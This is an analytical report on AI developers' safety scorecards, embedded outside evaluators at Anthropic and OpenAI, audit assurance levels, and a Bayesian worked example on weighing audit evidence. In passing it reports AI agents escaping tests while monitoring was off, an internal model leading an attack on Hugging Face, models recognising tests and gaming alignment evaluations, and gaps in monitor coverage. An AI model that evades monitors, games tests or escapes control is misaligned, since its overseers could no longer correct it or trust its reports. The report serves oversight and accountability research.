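Two other scorecards measure narrower things. In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators of conduct, such as testing models for dangers and sharing information with the government. It counts only evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, so the scores cover the commitments' first year and a half and don't show how the companies behave now.

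OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, averaged 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the other ten companies. Within the Forum, OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 82 per cent, and the four ordinary for-profits (Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) averaged 71. The gap between members and non-members was about three times the gap associated with legal form.

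We can't conclude that joining the Forum made companies safer. Its members are among the largest developers of advanced models, while some of the other signatories, such as Adobe and Salesforce, mainly sell other software. Wang and colleagues point out that some commitments made little sense for such companies. Membership was also the main way to earn one of the 30 points, which was given for belonging to a group that shares information about risks.

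A zero in this study may mean only that a company published nothing. Eleven of the 16 companies got no points for protecting their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Some may have had good protection but not disclosed it for security reasons. A point can also mislead. Meta got one for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms hides child abuse from detection. In the 2026 index, an expert marked Meta down over children's safety, citing a jury finding of $375 million. The two assessments don't conflict, because the earlier study gave credit for helpful steps regardless of what else the company was doing.

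The other scorecard, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), grades only written policies. It scored twelve safety frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median was 18 per cent, and scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere, a developer of AI for businesses, to 34 per cent for Anthropic. A framework that combined the best provisions from all twelve would have scored 51 per cent, so most companies could have improved a great deal by copying one another. The study graded Anthropic's policy of May 2025, before the company weakened its promise to pause.

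The three scorecards overlap on only a few developers:

| Developer | Overall practice, 2026 (Future of Life Institute) | Disclosed conduct to the end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Wording of the framework (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 80% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 83% | 33% |
| Google | 2.01 | 77% | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 67% | 21% |
| xAI | 0.65 | Made no commitments | 16% |

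Anthropic and OpenAI lead in all three columns, which is some evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on one panel's opinions. But the size of their lead depends heavily on what the assessors measured. Google was 6 points behind OpenAI on disclosed conduct and 13 behind on wording. Google's framework scored slightly lower than Meta's because it uses looser phrases, such as that safeguards may change "if deemed necessary". Stelling and colleagues note that AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers safety research and other evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

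Precise wording lets outsiders check whether a company kept its commitments. They can check whether it stopped training at a stated level of danger, but not whether it kept a promise that it "may consider" stopping. But a company can also write a good rule and ignore it. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, whose framework committed it to sharing the results of its safety tests. It released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. xAI's draft framework had also set specific limits on dangerous capabilities, which the final version left out. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits in tests of its hacking ability, but an assessor who read only the final framework wouldn't know that those limits had existed.

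A company can also do more than it writes down. Amazon, an ordinary for-profit whose customers care about security, earned 74 per cent for describing its security measures, the highest score on that subject. Anthropic and OpenAI each got 40 per cent. The study can't show whether Amazon's models are better protected or whether a company that sells secure computing is simply used to describing its security in detail.

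International commitments give a simpler test, because anyone can check whether a company published the document it promised. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies including Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks. Those two had not done so by the time of the 2026 index. Google, Meta and xAI had published theirs, although the frameworks were weak in places. All five are ordinary for-profits, so legal form doesn't explain why some kept the promise and others didn't.

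### Do they all put money first?

Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, compares legal structures with conduct more directly in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a November 2026 report for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. The report examines Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all say they work for the benefit of humanity. But Lévesque argues that developing AI takes so much money that all three end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest".

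The grades mostly support this argument's claim about legal structure. Google has no special safeguard in its charter, yet its grades matched those of the two benefit corporations in risk assessment and OpenAI's in current harms. All three companies weakened their promises to pause. Anthropic's higher overall score could come from its structure, but its founders' views would explain it equally well.

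The grades are much less useful for testing whether companies always put profit ahead of safety when the two conflict. Many of the indicators reward inexpensive steps, such as publishing a model's standing instructions or a whistleblowing policy. A company could take all of these steps and still compromise on safety whenever it became expensive. So Anthropic could deserve its higher grade even if Lévesque were right about how it resolves serious conflicts.

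Companies' decisions are better evidence when the safer choice would clearly cost them money. The weakened pledges support Lévesque, since the companies relaxed them as they became more costly to keep. Against Lévesque's view, the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. Some of the institute's experts still criticised Anthropic's military work, but the refusal gave up revenue. Anthropic also announced its training delay eleven days after Lévesque's report came out.

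Lévesque's conclusion is too strong as written, because it covers "any" conflict and at least one seems to have gone the other way. Lévesque could reply that such decisions please employees and customers and so eventually increase profits, but then, as with the 2024 argument about profit-maximisers, no conduct could count against the conclusion. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that legal structure has not reliably protected safety commitments once they became expensive.

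Lévesque's advance summary, *Coming Soon* (2026), predicts that stock-market listings will further reduce the incentive to put the mission first, though they also give activist shareholders and securities regulators new ways to hold companies to their word. This is plausible, but listed companies' safety scores already differ widely. Google and Meta have both been listed for more than a decade, and their scores in the 2026 index differ by 0.69, slightly more than the difference between Anthropic and Google (0.65).

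## Evaluators inside the companies: what they see and what companies do about it

Public scorecards rely mostly on documents that companies choose to release. No grader could have learned from those documents that OpenAI's monitoring software wasn't running on the tests from which its agents escaped in July 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with inside access to a developer's models, staff or records.

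### Testing a model and auditing a company

An evaluator tests a model by giving it tasks and measuring what it does. An evaluator who audits a company also checks how people train, monitor and use the model, and whether the company's claims about this are true.

Until recently, most work by outside evaluators was testing. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* explains that, since GPT-4, outside teams have examined early versions of the company's models before release. For GPT-5, they looked at hacking, deception, planning laboratory experiments and the ability to work alone for long periods.

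Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model isn't enough. A model can do damage inside the company long before its release. Much of the risk depends on the procedures around the model, such as whether monitors cover every use of it. And a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo, which specialises in models that deceive their developers, wants to do embedded work, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But it is right that a test of the final version couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development.

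Suppose a monitor catches 95 per cent of the attacks that testers plant, but the company runs it on only 60 per cent of its agents' work. If attacks are equally likely everywhere, the monitor will catch 0.95 × 0.6, or 57 per cent of them. A tester would report the 95 per cent figure, but an auditor who checked where the monitor was running would find that the overall rate was 57 per cent.

Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means judging the whole after assessing only one part. They want auditors to cover a company's software, hardware and decision-making, and four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

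### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues also proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, using information the company supplies | Much of what the company says | Yes; the best of practice in January 2026 |
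| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Less, though the company's statements still matter | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Few assumptions, but serious deception remains possible | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out any deception that would change the conclusions | Nothing important | Not yet |

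Suppose a developer says it monitored every agent it ran last month. At AAL-1, an auditor might test the monitor and accept the company's word that it was always on. At AAL-2, the auditor could go through the logs and interview the staff who ran the agents. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to be sure the company had no hidden computers and had deleted no logs. Brundage and colleagues think neither the technology nor the organisations needed for the two highest levels exist, and they ask the leading developers to start trying out methods.

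The distinction matters when a company announces that it has passed an audit. An AAL-1 audit is good evidence about a model if the company is honest, but it does little to show whether the company is honest.

### METR's work at Anthropic

METR's arrangement with Anthropic was probably the broadest of autumn 2026. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. It also says evaluators should neither own shares in the company they assess nor depend on it financially or operationally.

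Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to remove certain sensitive information.

METR's first large study under these publication rules, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November. It assesses how much faster Anthropic was improving its models now that AI does part of the work. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the study, from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They held about 15 interviews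 and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Most of the study took place before Anthropic announced the employee-like access, and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models.

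METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. Its estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up.

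Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable reason, since helping other developers move faster could make the race more dangerous. But readers can't tell whether the missing evidence supports METR's conclusion, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. As a safeguard, METR has the right to disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted evidence. It used this right and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

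The access was most useful where METR could compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of that report, which METR was allowed to read. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

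METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but held that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement was not false, but it left out how close and how uncertain the estimate was. Readers of the public report could not have found this disagreement without METR.

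### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman had promised in September that outside evaluators at OpenAI would have employee-like access too. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, for narrower work:

| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | It needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what employees tell it |
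| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing monitors missed | The first phase covers that one run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect problems such as deception | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

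Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within the reinforcement learning run that OpenAI selected, and can sample the model at different points. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a further test of the company's monitors.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and that Apollo will publish two reports. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

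Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has published the most detailed terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work from early December. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will see a handful of models, including at least one that is internal. They can read the models' raw reasoning, a selection of OpenAI's alignment tests and many records of earlier runs. They can also ask for more. OpenAI decides whether to grant these requests, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Transluce says this access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

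Transluce cannot publish results about internal models, which is a serious restriction because an internal model led the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed similar behaviour in another internal model, the public might learn nothing about it. But the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee will get the full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can complain to it directly. This gives the committee a source of information besides OpenAI's managers, which it badly needs if it has no staff of its own.

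Critics focused on the assessors' limited access to employees. Apollo can talk freely only to people OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches it, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which is unlikely to reassure staff after the October dismissals. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that employees "help you find your blind spots".

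OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Assessors can ask to meet other employees, and they can use an established process to get the company to confirm what they learn informally. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. That seems right. A company that discloses training records and unreleased models takes a real risk of embarrassment, even though it chose what to disclose.

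METR's work at Anthropic looks closest to AAL-2 under the standards Brundage and colleagues proposed, because it used internal data and interviews to answer a question about the whole company. Transluce's pilot is closer to AAL-1. Nobody at either company could rule out a determined effort to deceive the evaluators.

### Payment and permission

METR took no money from Anthropic for its study, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, though both companies supply computing power. Anthropic does pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards, and that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Anthropic's revenue averaged more than $1 billion a week in the third quarter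 of 2026.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. A central pool was one of the reforms that made Gujarat's auditors honest. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, so it could lose work if a finding frightened those businesses.

Even an unpaid evaluator may worry about losing access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's consent for the fuller assessment.

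Companies can also control when findings are published. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time for the company to fix problems before publication. This delay is normal and sensible for a security hole that criminals could use, but harder to justify for a finding about the company's management, which nobody outside could exploit. OpenAI's rules also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and evaluators.

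### The White House deadline

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised, among other things, to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but the accord gave no dates. The White House published some on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

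All of this is voluntary. The companies have a deadline for hiring an auditor but none for completing an audit, so signing a contract by December 31 would be enough. The deadlines do not prevent a company from choosing a lenient auditor, giving it a narrow subject or keeping the results private, and they do not require anyone to act on the findings.

The deadline will probably change little at Anthropic and OpenAI, which already have outside assessors. It could matter more at SpaceX, whose subsidiary xAI released Grok 4 without the usual report of test results. The Chinese developers and Mistral haven't signed.

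A public date still has some value, because on 1 January anyone can ask each company who its auditor is, and a company without an answer will have broken a simple promise. It will be much harder to judge whether the auditor is any good.

### What companies do with the findings

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in companies' decisions. The best evidence on how much weight they carry comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study by four researchers for Harvard's Belfer Center.

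The researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published on the most capable AI models between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. The researchers classed 211 of them as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.

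The researchers then looked for a company response to each of the 179 findings. They counted only specific and proportionate measures, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the measure publicly and attribute it to the finding. They found such a response for 25 findings and none for the other 154 (86 per cent).

Governments did little better. The researchers found some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

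The 86 per cent figure may overstate the share of problems that companies ignored. A company may fix a problem without saying who found it, or because its own staff had found it first. It may keep quiet about a new safeguard so that attackers don't learn how it works. It may replace the model, or conclude for good reasons that the evaluators were wrong. Evaluators often warn a company privately, and if it fixes the fault before they publish, the finding may never appear in a report. The researchers also had to judge which responses were proportionate, and others might have counted more of them.

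The true repair rate could therefore be almost anything from 14 per cent up. It is 14 per cent if companies quietly fixed none of the 154, and 57 per cent, or 102 of the 179 significant findings, if they quietly fixed half. The researchers claim only that there is limited public evidence of consistent responses.

But the silence is a problem even if companies made most of the repairs. Someone comparing a developer that fixes everything with one that fixes nothing would find the same blank record for both, and so couldn't credit the first or criticize the second. Outsiders could repeat the original test on a newer model, but a better score might mean either that the company had fixed the fault or that it had trained the model to pass that test. To tell which, they would need to know what the company changed.

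The researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal procedures for companies to respond to findings and for evaluators to verify the fixes. A simple procedure might give a company 60 days to say that it has fixed a problem, when it will fix it, or why it disagrees. Even an unconvincing reply would give outsiders something to check. The nuclear regulator could keep Millstone's reactors shut until the owner fixed them, whereas METR and Transluce can only publish their findings.

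Stephen Casper, one of the four researchers, also contributed to Brundage's proposal for more auditing, so the study's recommendations are unsurprising. Its counts are more informative, because anyone can challenge them using the published reports and companies' statements.

### Are the evaluators good enough?

Some critics think that embedded evaluators are too close to the companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors. For example, an accountant who had dated or lived with someone at the audited company would generally have a conflict of interest.

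Gyges also objects to Dario Amodei's comparison with banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Those supervisors are backed by a government, while Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. This objection is stronger than the one about friendships. Anthropic replies that evaluators don't reduce its responsibility and only make it easier to verify. That is fair, but it concedes that evaluators can't stop anything.

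METR's later conduct partly answers the question of whether it is independent. Seven weeks after Gyges wrote, METR said publicly that Anthropic had removed most of its best evidence and might have crossed a warning threshold. An evaluator anxious to please Anthropic would have left out at least the first point. But METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, so nobody has yet seen how either would respond if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use.

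Shared assumptions may be harder to notice than friendships. OpenAI's first assessments all focus on alignment and its safeguards, the main concern of the community that Apollo and METR come from. They leave out most of what Brundage and colleagues wanted auditors to cover, including data theft and harm to vulnerable users. An evaluator who has spent years thinking about misaligned models may fail to notice that a chatbot encourages self-harm. The defenders' best reply is that models did escape from tests in 2026, so the specialists' focus was sensible. Anthropic has also brought in SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

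Doubts about expertise apply to the whole field. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports questions about both the state of the science and independence. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would undermine its developers, and a good score on an alignment test may only mean that the model learned in training to game it. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish their evidence so that many people can argue about it and work out standards.

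Apollo proposes a narrower task, in which a developer states specific safety claims and evaluators try to confirm or refute each one. Apollo is using this approach at OpenAI, where one of the four claims is that models have not attempted to subvert safeguards during internal use. A claim like that is at least clear enough to be refuted. Even so, Cotra's point is a strong argument against redaction. A trusted evaluator's verdict can substitute for the evidence when experts agree on how to interpret it, but when they are unsure, as METR and Anthropic were, the verdict depends much more on who gave it.

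Evaluators are also few and slow. METR spent about 1,100 hours on a single question, with two and a half people working 40-hour weeks for eleven weeks. An American nuclear site gets about as many hours of inspection in a year after the latest cuts, and its inspectors have decades of rules to check against. METR's review of Anthropic's July models appeared 16 weeks after the date it covered. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old rate, it made about as much progress in those 16 weeks as it previously would have in 32.

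Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, and suggest that its conclusions should lapse automatically when the facts behind them change. Evaluators would review slow-moving areas such as governance periodically, return after a major release or serious incident, and use software to monitor whatever changes daily. Embedded staff can do this more easily than a team that has to negotiate new access each time, if the company lets them stay.

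### What California can verify

Unlike the White House accord, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, is binding. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning behind the law. Companies know most about their own technology, so the law lets them design their safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence about those practices. Government bodies can then verify what companies claim about the risks and about how well their precautions work.

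The state can compare a company's safety framework with what the company later does, and look for patterns in reports of serious incidents. That is more than journalists or groups that publish scorecards can do with voluntary disclosures, but less than a nuclear inspector can do, because the state depends heavily on information from the companies it is checking. A company also can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and OpenAI at first didn't notice the Hugging Face attack.

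The Carnegie report lists three tasks for California: increasing the supply of capable evaluators, ensuring that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and preparing for AI that fully automates AI research. METR's findings at Anthropic make the third task more urgent. The state would also find it hard to hire evaluators, since it would be recruiting from the same small field as the companies. One of the report's thirteen authors now works at Anthropic, and one of its advisers now works at OpenAI.

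New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. SB 53 does not yet require independent audits, though OpenAI has asked California to add them.

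## How far each kind of evidence should move a judgement: a worked example

Suppose an assessor knows that a developer has a worrying form of ownership, that its 12 releases so far have caused no disaster, and that an outside auditor has just given it a favourable report. The assessor can use probability theory to combine this evidence. The developer is invented and all the inputs are illustrative, so the results don't describe any real company.

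The assessor wants to know whether the developer would release a model that its own tests showed to be unsafe. In this example, a developer is unsafe if it would release such a model and safe if it would hold the model back. Before looking at the evidence, the assessor puts the chance that this developer is unsafe at 20 per cent. If 1,000 developers looked the same at this stage, 200 would be unsafe and 800 safe.

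### Ownership adds two points

Suppose the bad form of ownership raises the risk by 10 per cent. That is roughly how much death rates rose in the nursing homes that private equity firms bought, and nobody has measured a similar effect for AI developers. The increase is relative, so the assessor multiplies:

20% × 1.10 = 22%

An effect of this size can matter a great deal across a sector, as it did in the nursing homes, so a regulator deciding whether to allow such purchases should take it seriously. But it is little help in judging one company, because 220 of every 1,000 developers with the worse form of ownership would be unsafe, compared with 200 of every 1,000 with the better form.

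### Twelve releases without a disaster

Assume that every release has the same chance *p* of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The chance of 12 releases without a disaster is then (1 − *p*)¹². If *p* is 5 per cent, that chance is 54 per cent, so a clean record would be unsurprising. If *p* is 22 per cent, the chance is only 5 per cent. At any higher *p*, a clean record would be less likely still, so statisticians call 22 per cent the upper 95 per cent limit.

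The rule of three gives a quick estimate of this limit, about 3/*n* when there have been no disasters in *n* releases. Here that is 3/12, or 25 per cent, though the approximation is better when *n* is above 30. Drug researchers use the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. An assessor can also choose a different confidence level, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends for small samples. At 80 per cent confidence, the limit for 12 releases is about 13 per cent.

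The risk could be far below this limit, but twelve releases are too few to show that it is. The developer would need about 300 releases without a disaster to bring the limit down to 1 per cent.

Both assumptions are also doubtful. Newer models can do more, so they can probably do more damage. If only the last three could have caused a disaster, the relevant record is three releases and the limit is 63 per cent. The releases aren't fully independent either, because the same staff probably tested all of them and may have missed the same fault each time.

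*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm and how long it followed its patients. The same questions apply to a developer's safety record. A model that went on sale last week adds almost nothing to that record, and a company that takes months to notice what its models have done may have a clean record only because it hasn't looked for harm.

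*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader mistake, which it calls the Lucretius problem, in which people infer future risks only from what has already happened. It proposes that one group write detailed scenarios of AI disasters and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and costly each would be. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In 2024 a federal programme asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb in Atlanta.

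### A favourable audit and Bayes' rule

Suppose the auditor gives a favourable report to 90 per cent of safe developers and 30 per cent of unsafe ones. Of the 1,000 developers, 720 safe ones and 60 unsafe ones would get a favourable report. The chance that a developer with a favourable report is unsafe is therefore 60 / 780, or 7.7 per cent.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer and makes it easier to add more evidence. It uses odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. A 20 per cent chance is odds of 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25. It also uses a likelihood ratio, which here is the chance of seeing the evidence if the developer is unsafe, divided by the chance of seeing it if the developer is safe. *Bayes at the Bedside*, a paper on interpreting a blood test for multiple sclerosis, gives the rule in this form:

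new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

For the favourable report, the likelihood ratio is 0.30 / 0.90, or one-third. The new odds are 0.25 × 1/3 = 0.083. The assessor converts these odds back into a probability by dividing them by one plus the odds, which gives 0.083 / 1.083 = 7.7 per cent.

An unfavourable report has a likelihood ratio of 0.70 / 0.10, or 7. The odds become 0.25 × 7 = 1.75, and the probability is 1.75 / 2.75, or 64 per cent. An unfavourable report moves the judgement much further than a favourable one because safe developers rarely get unfavourable reports.

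The starting probability matters as much as the test. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) gives the example of a blood test for prostate cancer with a likelihood ratio of about 10. If an 80-year-old man's chance of cancer was 80 per cent before the test, a positive result raises it to 98 per cent. For a 25-year-old whose chance was 0.5 per cent, the same result raises it to less than 5 per cent.

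The assessor can now express the other evidence as likelihood ratios too. Raising the probability from 20 per cent to 22 raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.282, so ownership has a likelihood ratio of 1.13. Now suppose each release by an unsafe developer has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and a safe developer's releases have none. An unsafe developer would then have an 89 per cent chance of making 12 releases without a disaster (0.99¹²), so the accident record has a likelihood ratio of 0.89.

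| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Bad form of ownership | 1.13 | 22% |
| 12 releases without a disaster | 0.89 | 18% |
| Favourable report, honestly published | 0.33 | 7.7% |
| Unfavourable report | 7 | 64% |

*Data processing of qualitative results from an interlaboratory comparison*, a study of tests for a grapevine disease, uses a common scale for such ratios. Ratios above 10 or below 0.1 often settle the question, those from 5 to 10 or 0.1 to 0.2 shift a judgement moderately, and those from 2 to 5 or 0.2 to 0.5 shift it a little. On this scale, even the honest favourable report is fairly weak evidence, and ownership and the accident record are too weak to fall in any of these ranges.

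### Softened and withheld reports

So far the public has seen whatever the auditor found. But Brundage and colleagues warn that public information rarely shows whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding, and the factory audits in Gujarat are a reminder of how common false reports can be. Suppose that four in five unfavourable reports are softened into favourable ones before publication. Among the 1,000 developers, the auditor reaches an unfavourable view of 140 unsafe ones and 80 safe ones. Softening changes the reports on 112 of the unsafe developers and 64 of the safe ones:

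| Published report | Unsafe developers | Safe developers | Chance that the developer is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 60 + 112 = 172 | 720 + 64 = 784 | 172 / 956 = 18% |
| Unfavourable | 140 − 112 = 28 | 80 − 64 = 16 | 28 / 44 = 64% |

The favourable report now lowers the assessor's estimate only from 20 per cent to 18. The auditor's tests are as good as before, but almost every developer gets a favourable report. An unfavourable report is as informative as ever, because softening removed the same share of them from both groups.

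Incentives therefore affect the judgement directly, because ownership adds two points to the risk. They also affect how much the audit counts. Depending on the incentives of the auditor and the developer, a favourable report should leave the estimate at either 7.7 or 18 per cent, a difference of about ten points, so who chose the auditor, who paid and who could edit the report matter more here than who owns the developer.

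If unsafe developers got every bad report softened and safe developers never interfered, all 200 unsafe developers and 720 of the safe ones would have favourable reports. The chance that a developer with a favourable report was unsafe would then be 200 / 920, or 22 per cent, which is slightly higher than it was before the report.

Now suppose that developers withhold their unfavourable reports instead of softening them. If readers know that a report was due, its absence is as strong a sign of danger as a bad report would be. Of the 220 silent developers, 140 are unsafe, so silence raises the probability that a developer is unsafe from 20 per cent to 64 per cent. In practice some reports are merely late, which would make silence weaker evidence. Silence is also much weaker evidence if readers don't know whether there was an audit. Suppose only half of the developers were audited, and that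 safe and unsafe developers were equally likely to be chosen. The silent group then consists of 500 that had no audit, 100 of them unsafe, and 110 that are hiding a bad report, 70 of them unsafe. Silence now raises the probability only to 170 / 610, or 28 per cent.

If a developer announces an audit, its subject and its publication date in advance, readers can learn more from its later silence. But they may still not be suspicious enough. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which some participants could share private information with others or withhold it. They shared good news and withheld bad news, and many recipients were not suspicious enough of the missing information unless they got repeated feedback. A developer can therefore gain by hiding a bad report even when readers have enough information to infer that it is bad.

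### When ownership outweighs a report

The balance between ownership and the audit depends on how strong the ownership effect is and how honestly the report was published. This table combines the two, assuming that the auditor is equally accurate whoever owns the developer:

| Risk under the bad form of ownership | Ownership alone | After an honest favourable report | After a favourable report when four in five bad ones are softened |
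|---|---|---|---|
| 10% higher | 22% | 8.6% | 19.8% |
| 50% higher | 30% | 12.5% | 27% |
| Twice as high | 40% | 18% | 37% |
| Three times as high | 60% | 33% | 57% |

The honest report divides the odds by three. To offset this, ownership would have to triple the odds from 0.25 to 0.75, which raises the probability from 20 to 43 per cent. Ownership therefore outweighs an honest report only if it more than doubles the risk. With softening, an increase in risk of about 11 per cent is enough.

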